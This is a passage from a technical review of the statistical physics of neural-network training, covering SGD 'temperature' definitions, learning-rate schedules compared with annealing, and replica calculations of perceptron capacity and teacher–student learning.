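Ignashin and colleagues then tested their theory on a small language model with 6.6 million weights, trained on text from Wikipedia. They started 50 SGD runs from the same point and measured how far the runs spread along the 20 directions of highest curvature. At each of three learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01, the spread levelled off at about the same value in all these directions, as the formula σᵢ² = ηcᵢ/(2bλᵢ) predicts when noise is proportional to curvature. The plateau also rose in proportion to the learning rate. They adjusted one constant at the lowest learning rate and kept it for the other two. The diffusion formula underestimated the plateau by a margin that grew with the learning rate, while the formula for finite steps still fit.

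In a much smaller model, where the whole Hessian could be computed, the spread of the weights along nearly flat directions kept growing throughout the measurements. Along a direction with no curvature, nothing pulls the weights back, so even weak noise produces a random walk. No stationary distribution exists along such a direction, so a temperature defined by one is undefined there.

### Smaller fluctuations in flatter directions

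In thermal equilibrium, a particle wanders further where the energy surface is flatter. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found the opposite in SGD. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST, with a learning rate of 0.1 and mini-batches of 50, until the loss was low and changing slowly. They then followed the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for ten epochs and used principal component analysis to rank the directions in which the weights varied, from most variance to least. The weights drifted steadily along the first direction and moved like a random walk along the others, with 35 directions accounting for over 90% of the remaining variance.

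For each direction they measured the flatness F, the width of the region in which the loss stays below e ≈ 2.7 times its minimum. The variance fell steeply with flatness, approximately as

σ² ∝ F^(−4),

for different learning rates and batch sizes. Since curvature is proportional to 1/F², a Boltzmann distribution would have σ² ∝ F², and noise proportional to curvature would give a stationary variance that does not depend on F. The measured relation is further from equilibrium than either.

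However, the variance over ten epochs may differ from the stationary variance. A displacement of the weights in a direction of curvature λ takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to decay. Ten epochs of MNIST with batches of 50 are 12,000 steps, so at η = 0.1 the weights do not have time to relax in any direction with curvature below about 0.0008. In those directions the weights diffuse freely, and their variance is proportional to the noise, not to the noise divided by the curvature. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, this gives σ² ∝ F^(−2).

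Feng and Tu's theory works in the same way. They modelled each mini-batch loss as a valley with a random position and width, assumed that relaxation was slow because the loss was small, and obtained an exponent of 2. They suggested that nonlinear effects and the theory's approximations explain the gap between 2 and 4. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives an inverse relation between variance and flatness from first principles for networks without nonlinear units.

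Neither Feng and Tu's result nor the equal plateaus in the language model fit a single temperature, but on this reading the two results need not conflict. Flat directions fluctuate less at first because they receive less noise, and they catch up only if training runs at a constant learning rate for long enough.

### Comparing fluctuation with response

A physicist who doubts that a system is in equilibrium can measure its temperature without relying on the strength of the noise. The physicist first records how quickly the undisturbed system's state loses its correlation with an earlier state, then applies a small constant force and records how far the system moves. By the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, the response in equilibrium is proportional to the lost correlation at every delay, with constant 1/T. A plot of response against correlation is therefore a straight line in equilibrium,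 but may be curved otherwise.

Mignacco and Urbani calculated this plot for a single-layer network that separates two clouds of points. They used dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the interacting weights with one representative weight and becomes exact as the numbers of dimensions and examples go to infinity together. The theory applies to SGD at finite learning rates and does not assume that the noise is normally distributed or constant.

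When the network could not fit all the examples, SGD reached a steady state and the plot was close to a straight line. This is better evidence for a temperature than a match in the overall size of fluctuations, because one number described the relation at all long delays. The temperature increased with the learning rate, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, and approached zero as the learning rate did.

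The temperature was highest at an intermediate batch size and fell towards zero for both very small batches and batches close to the full data, so it does not follow η/b. Much of this is probably because Mignacco and Urbani sum the gradients in a mini-batch instead of averaging them. If each example is in the batch with probability f, the variance of the sum is proportional to f(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0 and f = 1. The variance of an average would be proportional to (1 − f)/f, which falls steadily as f grows. The effect of batch size at a fixed learning rate therefore depends on whether the gradients are summed or averaged.

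They also studied a version of SGD in which each example stays in the mini-batch for some time before another replaces it. This version had a single temperature only at delays longer than that time. At shorter delays the plot was curved, because the noise at one step resembled the noise at the step before.

When the network could fit every example, the temperature approached zero and training stopped at a solution. To compare noise levels in this case, Mignacco and Urbani started two copies of the network from the same weights, gave them different mini-batches and measured the distance between the solutions they reached. The distance responded to learning rate and batch size in much the same way as the temperature had when the network could not fit every example. The distance reflects how much noise affected the copies during training, but it isn't a temperature of the final state.

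### Tests of the free-energy law

In their free-energy experiments, Sadrtdinov and colleagues took yet another definition of temperature from thermodynamics, T = dU/dS, the change in average energy per unit change in entropy at a fixed volume. They trained two sizes of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, an 8-channel version too small to fit all the training images and a 64-channel version large enough to do so. They kept the weight vector at length 1 and the batch size at 128, and trained for 1.6 million steps at each of many learning rates. At each rate they recorded the average training loss U and estimated the entropy S from the distances between 1,000 successive snapshots of the weights.

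If SGD minimises the free energy U − TS, then each learning rate should have some temperature T at which its measured U and S give a lower free energy than those from any other learning rate. In the smaller network, such a T existed over a wide range of learning rates and rose smoothly with the rate. In the larger network, the same was true for rates between about 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, U and S both kept falling throughout training. The ratio of their changes, taken as the temperature at each moment, decayed towards zero because mini-batch noise vanishes at a perfect fit.

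The experiment is a limited test of the free-energy principle because it compares each distribution only with those that SGD produced at other learning rates, whereas the principle is about all possible distributions. Any process in which U rises with S along an upward-curving line would pass. The entropy estimate is also rough, because 1,000 snapshots are very few for a space with thousands of dimensions, and the method assumes that errors in the estimate do not distort its trend. The fall to zero is better supported, since it appears directly in the loss and does not depend on fine details of the entropy.

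### Weight decay as pressure

A related group, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), extended the analogy from temperature to pressure and volume in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*. They consider networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, not on its length r. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside most modern networks, give many weights this property.

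The loss is then constant along the line from the origin through the weights, so every gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector and every step makes the vector longer. Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls it back. Let λ be the strength of the weight decay, d the number of weights, and σ² the variance of the mini-batch gradient in each direction at length 1. The gradient is inversely proportional to r, so what matters for the direction of the weights is the effective learning rate η/r². Growth and shrinkage balance when

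λr² = (d − 1)(η/r²)σ²/2.

Now call λ the pressure p, r²/2 the volume V and (η/r²)σ²/2 the temperature T. The balance becomes

pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2,

which has the form of the ideal gas law. Stronger weight decay compresses the weights into a smaller sphere, as higher pressure compresses a gas.

If the noise is equal in all directions along the sphere, the stationary distribution is the Boltzmann distribution at this T, and it minimises the Gibbs energy U − TS + pV, as a gas does at constant pressure and temperature. In ordinary training the user fixes η rather than η/r². Solving for r then gives a temperature proportional to √(ηλσ²), and since σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size b, T is proportional to √(ηλ/b). Doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay raises the temperature by only 41%. Once such a network has settled, its temperature is therefore not proportional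 to η/b, even when the noise is uniform.

The gas law alone proves little about real networks. It restates the balance between growth and shrinkage, which requires only that the total noise be the same everywhere on the sphere. The entropy predictions are a stricter test. At a fixed temperature, for example, doubling the weight decay should lower the entropy by R ln 2, because the sphere shrinks. In experiments with trained networks, the predicted dependence of entropy on learning rate and weight decay closely matched the measurements. This agreement is notable because real noise is not uniform. However, entropy is one number for the whole distribution, so its predicted value can be correct even when the predicted distribution over directions is wrong.

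### The dispute over heavy tails

All these temperatures require the noise to have finite variance. In 2019, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban proposed that the variance may be infinite. They analysed gradient noise in deep networks and modelled it with α-stable distributions with α below 2, whose variance is infinite because the probability of a kick larger than x falls only as x^(−α). The weights would then make occasional long jumps, known as Lévy flights, and a temperature proportional to the variance would not exist.

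Mini-batch noise at fixed weights cannot literally have infinite variance, because a finite training set has finitely many gradients. The dispute is about whether the noise has heavy tails over the range of sizes that matters in practice, and what causes them. A histogram that pools the noise of many weights may look heavy-tailed even if each weight's noise is normal, because the noise variance differs so much between weights.

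Huang and Deng describe the question as actively debated and cite two other explanations. Hodgkinson and Mahoney showed in 2021 that heavy tails can arise from noise whose strength depends on the current weights. The one-dimensional model of Ignashin and colleagues has such noise because the random curvature H multiplies w. With η = 0.5, λ = 1 and Γ = 3.2, a typical step multiplies w by about 0.55 (the geometric mean), so most runs stay near the minimum. But a few unlucky mini-batches in a row can make w many times larger. Because the variance grows by 5% at each step, the steady distribution of w has infinite variance and a power-law tail, even though every random number in the model is normal.

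The other explanation is that most words are rare, and a mini-batch that contains a rare word can have an unusual gradient. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Kunstner and colleagues (2024) traced heavy-tailed gradients in language models to this imbalance in the data and not to SGD.

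These explanations are compatible, and the source of the tails may differ between networks and tasks. The source matters for whether the noise acts like a temperature. Rare words produce large but finite kicks, and a larger batch averages them out, which improves the diffusion approximation. Tails that come from multiplication by random curvatures also depend on the learning rate, and they can appear even if each mini-batch gradient is normally distributed.

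### Whether the definitions agree

For one weight in a quadratic bowl with constant noise and small steps, all the definitions of temperature give the same value. In the diffusion approximation, T = ηc/(2b) and the weight's variance is σ² = T/λ, where λ is the curvature, so curvature times variance is T. A constant force h moves the average position by h/λ, and dividing the variance by the shift per unit force, 1/λ, also gives T. The average loss U exceeds the minimum loss by λσ²/2 and the entropy S is (ln σ²)/2 plus a constant, so dU/dS = λσ², which is also T.

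Comparing fluctuation with response and measuring dU/dS can give different temperatures even in a system with only two directions. Suppose one direction has a temperature of 0.01 and the other 0.19. Comparing fluctuation with response along each direction recovers these two values. A small increase in the learning rate multiplies both variances by the same factor, so dU/dS is 0.10, the average of the two temperatures. A free-energy experiment can therefore yield one temperature that rises smoothly with the learning rate, even when the temperature differs between directions.

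| Definition of temperature | What it describes | Value when SGD comes to rest at a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| η/(2b) | The user's settings | Positive |
| ηcᵢ/(2b) | Strength of the noise in one direction | Zero |
| Curvature times variance | Size of the fluctuations in one direction | Zero |
| Fluctuation divided by response | Whether noise and resistance to a push balance as in equilibrium | Approaches zero |
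| dU/dS | Exchange of loss for entropy, averaged over directions | Approaches zero |

The ratio η/b can still be useful as a control setting. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, trained networks with two hidden layers at many values of η/b and of the variance of the initial weights. They found one region where the networks learned well, one where large initial weights kept the units stuck at their extreme values, and one at high η/b where fluctuations prevented learning. Such a map requires only that networks with the same η/b behave alike, not that their weights follow a Boltzmann distribution.

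The ratio is least informative for overparameterised networks. In the example with losses w²/2 and w², SGD with η = 0.1 and one example per batch has η/(2b) = 0.05 throughout training, but the weight converges to the shared minimum, where the other four definitions give a temperature of zero.

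## Is lowering the learning rate a form of annealing?

At a fixed learning rate η, SGD usually lowers the training loss to a certain level and then stalls. Mini-batch noise keeps the weights moving, and in a quadratic bowl with constant noise this holds the average loss ηc/(4b) above the minimum. Halving η halves this excess. A very small rate from the start would avoid most of the excess, but the weights would need far too many steps to get near the minimum. Training therefore usually starts with a large rate and lowers it later.

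A network that can fit every training example may avoid the stall at a low learning rate, but Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out that many large foundation models cannot fit every example because their training sets are too large.

### A valley with a sloping floor

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, model the loss surface of a language model as a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. The model has two weights:

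ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + a(y)x²/2.

Here y is the position along the valley, c(y) is the height of the floor and a(y) is the curvature of the sides. The weight x bounces across the valley and quickly reaches a steady distribution, while y moves slowly downhill. If the gradient noise has variance s², one SGD step changes the variance V of x to

V′ = (1 − ηa)²V + η²s².

At a small, fixed learning rate η, V settles at about ηs²/(2a), as in any quadratic bowl. The spread √V is therefore proportional to √η, and the amount it adds to the loss does not depend on the curvature a.

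Lowering η reduces the noise but also slows the motion that would let the weight lose its old spread. To cool as fast as possible, Liu and colleagues choose the η that minimises V′ at every step. The result is

η = aV/(a²V + s²) and 1/V′ = 1/V + a²/s².

1/V grows by the same amount at every step, so V and η both eventually fall as 1/t. The variance of an average falls in the same way with the number of measurements, and each gradient is in effect one more measurement of where the minimum is.

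Suppose a = 1, s² = 1 and η = 0.1, so that V starts at 1/19, or 0.053. The best rates are then 1/20, 1/21, 1/22 and so on, so the rate halves at the first step and falls gradually after that. This schedule reduces V to 0.0050 after 180 steps. Cutting the rate immediately to 0.01 and keeping it there gives 0.0063 after the same number of steps. Cutting it to 0.001 gives 0.037, because the weight moves too slowly to lose its old spread.

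Starting from a rate η, it takes about 2/(aη_min) − 2/(aη) steps to reach the spread that corresponds to a final rate η_min. This is never more than 2/(aη_min), however large η is, so a higher rate earlier in training should add little decay time.

Liu and colleagues relate these results to the laws of thermodynamics. The loss splits into the height of the floor and the fluctuations above it, as a change in a gas's energy splits into work and heat. Each steep direction adds the same amount to the loss, as in the equipartition theorem. After a sudden cut in the learning rate, the fluctuations approach their new level exponentially, like a hot object cooling against a cold one. These results hold for a noisy quadratic bowl but may not hold for a language model.

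### The fit to a language model

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, for 10,000 steps. The rate rose for 2,000 steps, stayed at 0.0006 for 7,000 and fell to a final value η_min over the last 1,000. For the larger values of η_min, the validation loss, measured on text outside the training set, followed

loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min.

On this line, training without any decay would end at 3.211. The line did not hold for small final rates. The loss was lowest at η_min ≈ 0.00005, and decaying further raised it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a decay too fast for the fluctuations to adjust, as in the example with the cut to 0.001.

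They estimated from the slope of the line that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the total, are steep. This estimate assumes equal noise in all of them, but the line would be straight even if the noise differed, because direction i adds ηcᵢ/(4b) to the loss and the sum of these terms is proportional to η. Ignashin and colleagues measured nearly equal spreads in directions of different curvature, which also counts against equipartition, because with equal spreads the steeper directions add more to the loss.

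In another experiment, Liu and colleagues compared stable rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, always ending at the same final rate. The loss depended mainly on the sum of the learning rates over the run, as expected if progress along the floor is proportional to the rate. They tested the 1/t decay only on quadratic bowls with 10,000 weights. It beat the other schedules tried when all curvatures were equal, but flatter directions needed a longer decay, so no single 1/t schedule suits a surface with many curvatures.

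### Warm-up, stable phase and decay

Most schedules for large models begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. A cosine schedule then multiplies the peak by (1 + cos πf)/2, where f is the fraction of post-warm-up steps completed. Warmup–stable–decay (WSD) holds the peak rate for most of the run and lowers it only in a final stretch. A cosine schedule requires fixing the length of training in advance, whereas a WSD run can continue at its peak rate indefinitely and branch off into a decay at any point.

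Under WSD the loss stays higher than under cosine for most of training, then drops sharply once the decay begins, often ending lower than cosine's. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed the valley picture to explain this in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*. A high rate moves the weights quickly along the valley, whose floor the paper calls a river, but keeps them bouncing high up the sides. Decay brings the weights down to the floor, and the loss then reflects progress that the bouncing had hidden.

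To test this, they trained a GPT-2-type model with 124 million weights on 20 billion tokens (word fragments), then continued for another 5 billion, once at a constant learning rate and once with decay. They measured the loss along the straight line between each continuation's starting and final weights. At the constant rate, the loss dipped between the two ends, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. With decay, it fell smoothly. This is direct evidence for the picture, though only along two lines in a space with 124 million dimensions.

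They also used a toy language to suggest where such valleys come from. Each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model must predict a name from a city. At the best weights, the total curvature for a city is 1 − Σp², where p runs over the probabilities of its names. A city where everyone is called Ken has curvature near zero, and one with two equally common names has curvature 0.5. Predictable words would then form the floor of the valley, while unpredictable words would form its sides.

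Real training runs are weaker evidence, because developers often change the data when they start the decay. *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, was trained in its final stage on a new mixture with 30% high-quality text, and its developers attributed the sharp drop in loss to that text. The curve's shape also has an explanation that assumes no valley. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a bound from convex optimisation theory that has the same shape as the WSD loss curve.

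Warm-up has a different explanation, which is that it keeps the early steps stable. In a direction of curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the motion becomes unstable when ηλ exceeds 2. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that the largest curvatures are very high just after training starts and then fall steeply. When they shortened the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then plateaued for a while. Over an eightfold range of peak learning rates, the warm-up length needed grew in proportion to the peak rate.

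### Searches for the best schedule

These schedules came from trial and error. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) searched more widely in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, with more than ten million short training runs on CIFAR-10 and more than a million on a language model with 8 million weights. One family of schedules in the search could start high, end high or peak anywhere, and its best members still had a warm-up and a decay.

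On CIFAR-10, the best flexible schedules reached a training error of about 6.3%, compared with 9.2% for cosine. On the language model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) improved only slightly, from 27.2 to about 26.7. Once a schedule had both warm-up and decay, the peak rate mattered much more than the exact shape. All the runs were deliberately too short to reach the lowest possible loss, because differences between schedules shrink in longer training.

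Theory can now predict some of these differences. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) gives a formula that splits the loss into a part still to be learned and the remaining effect of past noise. After being fitted to loss curves from one schedule, the formula predicted the curves under cosine and WSD for models with 400 million and 1 billion weights. The schedule that minimised the predicted loss resembled WSD, with a final rate far below a tenth of the peak. When tested on a 1-billion-weight model, this schedule reached a lower loss than the three standard schedules it was compared with.

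Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, solved for the best schedule under this formula:

loss at step k ≈ S(tₖ) + Σ K(tₖ − tⱼ) ηⱼ²,

where tₖ is the sum of the learning rates so far, S is the error still to be learned, and K measures how much of the noise from step j remains. In a valley with one curvature a, K falls as exp(−2at). With a wide range of curvatures it falls as a power of t, because flat directions lose their noise slowly. The best schedule then depends on the difficulty of the task. For easy tasks the rate should fall from the start. For hard ones it should stay at the highest stable value and fall only near the end, as in WSD.

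For hard tasks, a longer run needs a smaller share of its steps for decay but more decay steps in total. In one case (s = 0.25 and q = 2 in their notation), a run 64 times as long needs half the share and therefore 32 times as many decay steps. Longer runs also did better with longer decays in trials for *Puro-2B* (2026), a low-budget language model. These trials used models with 0.6 billion weights and also showed that higher peak rates need longer decays. In the valley model with a single curvature, the peak rate can have only a small effect on the decay length needed, and there is no reason for the length of the run to affect it.

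Researchers disagree about the best shape for the learning-rate decay. Some recommend a straight line to zero. Others prefer 1 − √x, where x is the completed fraction of the decay. This schedule halves the learning rate in the first quarter of the decay, and its early drop resembles that of the 1/t schedule. Li and colleagues show that, in their model, many shapes give the same rate of improvement with longer training, provided that the learning rate falls fast enough near the end.

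Weight decay complicates comparisons of schedules. Naganuma and colleagues found that stronger weight decay favours lowering the learning rate later. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the weights, so a step of the same size changes them by a larger proportion. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, matched the ratio of learning rate to weight norm (the length of the weight vector) between runs with very different learning rates. The loss curves typically agreed to within a few thousandths, less than the difference between runs with different random starts.

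### Raising the batch size instead

If decay works by lowering a temperature proportional to η/b, increasing the batch size b should have the same effect as lowering the rate. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues tested this in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017), which described learning-rate decay as simulated annealing. On CIFAR-10, they either divided the rate by five at several points in training or multiplied the batch size by five at those points. The training curves were almost identical when plotted against the number of passes through the data. Decaying the rate took about 80,000 steps and reached 94.3% test accuracy, while increasing the batch size took about 29,000 steps and reached 94.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the number of steps fell from 14,000 to under 6,000, and accuracy dropped slightly, by about as much as it varied between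 runs.

Replacing a cut in the learning rate with a larger batch is less simple for Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. When noise makes up most of the gradient, doubling the batch reduces this size by a factor of √2, so Adam takes relatively larger steps. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces each halving of the learning rate with a division by √2 and a doubling of the batch. On language models with 150 to 600 million weights, this matched the final loss of a cosine schedule with the same amount of computation. It needed about 36% fewer consecutive steps, which saves time if enough processors are available to process the larger batches in parallel.

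Zhou and colleagues, also using a version of Adam, found a different equivalence between changes in batch size and learning rate. In models with up to 170 million weights, multiplying the batch by 16 gave nearly the same loss curve as dividing the rate by 16, and so did multiplying the batch by four while dividing the rate by four. Dividing the rate by four alone gave a clearly different curve, although under the *Seesaw* rule it should match the curve for the sixteenfold batch. Some of the disagreement may arise because Zhou and colleagues made one large change, while Meterez and colleagues made many small ones.

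Increasing the batch size no longer substitutes for lowering the learning rate when batches are very large. Meterez and colleagues tried batches well above the critical size, beyond which larger batches use data less efficiently, and no schedule of growing batches matched cosine decay. They explain this with the example of a weight that always moves a fixed distance towards the minimum. If the minimum is at 0 and the weight starts at 0.05 and moves in steps of 0.1, it jumps between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, even if the gradient contains no noise. A larger batch cannot stop this motion, but a lower learning rate can. Learning-rate decay therefore removes some motion that is not thermal noise.

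### Comparison with simulated annealing

| | Simulated annealing | Learning-rate decay in the valley model |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Barriers between local minima | Fluctuations across one valley |
| Effect of a lower temperature | Fewer uphill moves | Smaller fluctuations, but also slower movement |
| Cooling schedule | c/ln(1 + t) for guaranteed success | About 1/t for the fastest fall in loss |
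| Result of cooling too fast | The search stays in a poor minimum | The weights keep part of their old spread |
| Start | Hot | Warm-up from near zero |
| Effect of reheating | Can destroy the solution | Fluctuations return, but progress along the floor remains |

The two cooling schedules differ so much because simulated annealing has to cross barriers. A temperature that falls as c/t works best within a valley, but it drops far too fast to satisfy Hajek's condition. Simulated annealing can therefore stay trapped forever under this schedule, as it can under geometric cooling. A run that cools too fast within a valley can recover if it continues at a moderate rate, since it has no barrier to cross.

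Experiments with reheating agree better with the valley model. Wen and colleagues raised the learning rate straight back to its peak at the end of a decay and continued training. In models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, this gave a lower loss than returning to the weights from before the decay, for the same total computation, so the decay had not wasted the progress made along the valley floor. Zhou and colleagues increased the batch size at different times in otherwise similar runs and found that the loss curves eventually merged, whereas the properties of a glass depend on how fast it cooled.

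Averaging the weights over the course of training can partly replace decay, which also suggests that decay mainly removes fluctuations. The average of many positions across a valley lies near the floor, even if each position is high up the side. In *Anytime Pretraining* (2026), a constant learning rate with weight averaging generally beat cosine decay at a very large batch size, in runs longer than the standard 20 tokens per weight. Conversely, *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that the advantage of decaying to zero rather than to a tenth of the peak learning rate grows as batches get smaller and noisier.

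### Effects of a large early learning rate

A large early learning rate may also change the solution that training reaches. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) compares networks that started at different rates and then trained further at lower ones. The best starting rates were above the highest fixed rate at which training converges. Smaller starting rates led to minima that became unstable when training continued at a larger rate, and with much larger ones, training failed to find a region of good solutions. This resembles the early phase of simulated annealing, when the search settles on a region before refining the details.

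A large initial learning rate can also improve generalisation without crossing barriers, by changing the order in which the network learns patterns. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019) analyses a small network trained on data with two kinds of pattern, one much noisier than the other. With a small initial rate, the network quickly fits the cleaner pattern and the loss becomes small. The examples that contain both patterns then produce little gradient, so the network learns the noisier pattern from too few examples and generalises worse.

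Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation closer to physics. They calculate that, in equilibrium at temperature T, the probability of a basin is proportional to exp(−F/T), with

F = L + (T/2) ln det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom and H is the Hessian there. Suppose one basin is deeper than another by 0.1 but 100 times as steep in one direction. The deeper basin is more probable only when T is below 0.1/(½ ln 100), or about 0.043, so cooling would shift the preference from the wide basin to the deep one.

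In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, small batches did lead to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones. But they compared runs with equal numbers of steps, so the runs with the largest batches had processed 16 times as much text as those with the smallest. The formula also requires the weights to cross the barriers between basins often enough to reach equilibrium, which can take extremely long at a low temperature. Their loss curves merged after different batch schedules, which is further evidence that the schedule has no lasting effect on which basin the weights settle in, or at least none that affects the loss. They acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain this merging.

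## What can be calculated about learning by averaging over random data?

Statistical mechanics can estimate how much a network can learn from a given number of examples, regardless of the training algorithm. The calculation treats the training set as quenched disorder, meaning randomness that stays fixed while the weights change, and averages over it.

The simplest case is the perceptron, a network with one layer of N weights w that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x for an input x. Suppose each of P random input patterns has a random label. The perceptron can store these patterns if some choice of weights produces all P labels correctly.

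Classical learning theory asks for a guarantee that covers every possible labelling. For patterns in general position the limit is P = N, because with N + 1 patterns exactly two of the 2^(N+1) labellings are impossible. But two failures among 2^(N+1) say little about what usually happens. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the labellings that a perceptron can store and found

2 Σ C(P−1, k), summed over k from 0 to N−1,

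where C(P−1, k) is a binomial coefficient. At P = 2N this is exactly half of all labellings. With 100 weights, the perceptron can store about 93% of labellings of 180 patterns and 9% of labellings of 220. With 1,000 weights, the corresponding figures for 1,800 and 2,200 patterns are above 99.999% and about 0.001%. The worst-case limit is therefore one pattern per weight, while the typical limit is two, and the typical limit becomes sharp as N grows.

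### The replica method

Cover's count works only for this simple case. In 1987 and 1988 Elizabeth Gardner, partly with Bernard Derrida, developed a method that also covers binary weights, safety margins and networks that learn a rule. It starts from Z, the fraction of all weight vectors of a fixed length that store the P patterns. Z varies enormously between pattern sets, so a few sets with large Z can dominate its average. But (ln Z)/N is self-averaging, like the free energy per spin of a spin glass, so its average describes a typical pattern set.

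Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, but averages of powers are often manageable. The replica method uses the identity

average of ln Z = limit as n → 0 of (1/n) ln(average of Zⁿ).

In the example with 1 and 100, the right side is 3.92 at n = 1, 2.57 at n = 0.1 and 2.33 at n = 0.01, and it approaches the correct value of 2.30 as n shrinks.

1. Let n be a whole number. Then Zⁿ is the probability that n weight vectors, chosen independently, all store the same patterns. These copies of the system are the replicas.
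2. Average over the patterns. The replicas now depend on each other, because they all face the same data.
3. Express the result through the overlaps q = (w·w′)/N between pairs of replicas, with every weight vector scaled to length √N. The inputs that one random pattern produces in the n replicas are jointly normal, and the overlaps are their correlations.
4. Let N go to infinity. The average of Zⁿ is a sum of terms of the form exp(N G), and the largest term dominates. This is the saddle-point method.
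5. Assume that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap q (replica symmetry), and let n go to zero.

With α = P/N patterns per weight, the typical value of (ln Z)/N is then

½ ln(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)) + α ⟨ln H(t√(q/(1 − q)))⟩,

evaluated where its derivative with respect to q is zero. Here H(u) is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds u, and the brackets average over a standard normal t. The order parameter q is the overlap of two typical solutions.

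As the number of patterns grows, the solutions become more alike and q approaches 1. In this limit, ln H(u) is about −u²/2 for positive u and close to zero for negative u, so the average in brackets is about −1/(4(1 − q)). The other terms are about 1/(2(1 − q)). The derivatives with respect to q cancel when α = 2, which is Gardner's capacity and agrees with Cover's count.

The replica method does not prove its results, because a function known at whole numbers can have more than one continuation to zero, the calculation takes N to infinity before n goes to zero, and replica symmetry can fail. For binary weights, each +1 or −1, letting q approach 1 gives an impossible capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27 patterns per weight. Each random pattern halves the expected number of solutions, so P patterns leave an average of 2^(N−P) of the original 2^N weight settings, and beyond one pattern per weight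 almost no pattern set has a solution.

Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard corrected this in 1989. The number of binary solutions must be a whole number, so it cannot shrink indefinitely without reaching zero, as a volume of continuous weights can. Solutions must therefore run out when the typical logarithm of their number reaches zero, at about 0.833 patterns per weight. At 0.9 patterns per weight, a network with 1,000 weights still has 2^100 solutions on average, but nearly every pattern set has none. The average comes from rare sets in which the patterns happen to favour a common direction.

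### The proof of the binary capacity

Mathematicians have since proved Gardner's capacity for continuous weights. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) credits Shcherbina and Tirozzi with the proof, which also covers positive safety margins. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) reports that such proofs rely on convexity, which binary weights lack. It adds that for a long time mathematicians knew only that the binary capacity was strictly between 0 and 1.

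Ding and Sun proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that the capacity is at least the predicted value, provided that a certain function of one variable is negative except at two points. Huang proved the matching upper bound, provided that a function of two variables is never positive. Both conditions were supported only by ordinary numerical calculation until Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, gave a computer-assisted proof using interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. Huang's condition was hard to prove because it covers an infinite plane, and the function comes arbitrarily close to zero on parts of it. Shmalo changed coordinates so that the plane became a bounded region. Together, the three papers show that the capacity is 0.8330786, the value that the replica calculation predicted 37 years earlier.

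The calculation also gives the overlap q between two typical solutions. For binary weights, q is 0.564 at capacity, so two typical solutions agree on only 78% of their weights. Binary solutions are therefore still far apart when they disappear, whereas continuous solutions shrink towards a single point as the perceptron approaches capacity.

### A teacher and a student

Random labels give a perceptron no rule to generalise, so physicists study generalisation by having a second perceptron, the teacher, supply the labels. The first perceptron, the student, is trained on these examples without access to the teacher's weights. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) sets out this model, in which the order parameter is the overlap R = (w·w₀)/N between the student's weights w and the teacher's w₀. The replica calculation treats the teacher as one more replica alongside those of the student.

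For random inputs, the overlap determines the generalisation error. Student and teacher disagree on the inputs that lie between their two dividing planes, and these make up a fraction

ε = arccos(R)/π

of all inputs. An overlap of 0 gives an error of 50%, an overlap of 0.5 gives 33%, and an overlap of 0.9 still gives 14%.

With continuous weights, the error falls smoothly as examples accumulate. With binary weights it drops suddenly to zero. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes a limit in which the calculation is short. The student follows the Boltzmann distribution at a high temperature T, with the number of training errors as its energy, and receives P = aTN examples. In this limit R is the only order parameter, and the free energy divided by NT is

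f(R) = a arccos(R)/π − s(R),

where s(R) is the entropy per weight of binary vectors with overlap R:

s(R) = −((1 + R)/2) ln((1 + R)/2) − ((1 − R)/2) ln((1 − R)/2).

A perfect student has R = 1 and f = 0. For small a, a poor student has the lowest free energy, because there are so many poor students. At a ≈ 1.70 the poor state, with R = 0.58 and an error of 30%, has the same free energy as the perfect one. With any more data the equilibrium error is zero. This is a first-order transition, like the freezing of water. The poor state remains a local minimum of the free energy until a ≈ 2.08, just as water can stay liquid below its freezing point.

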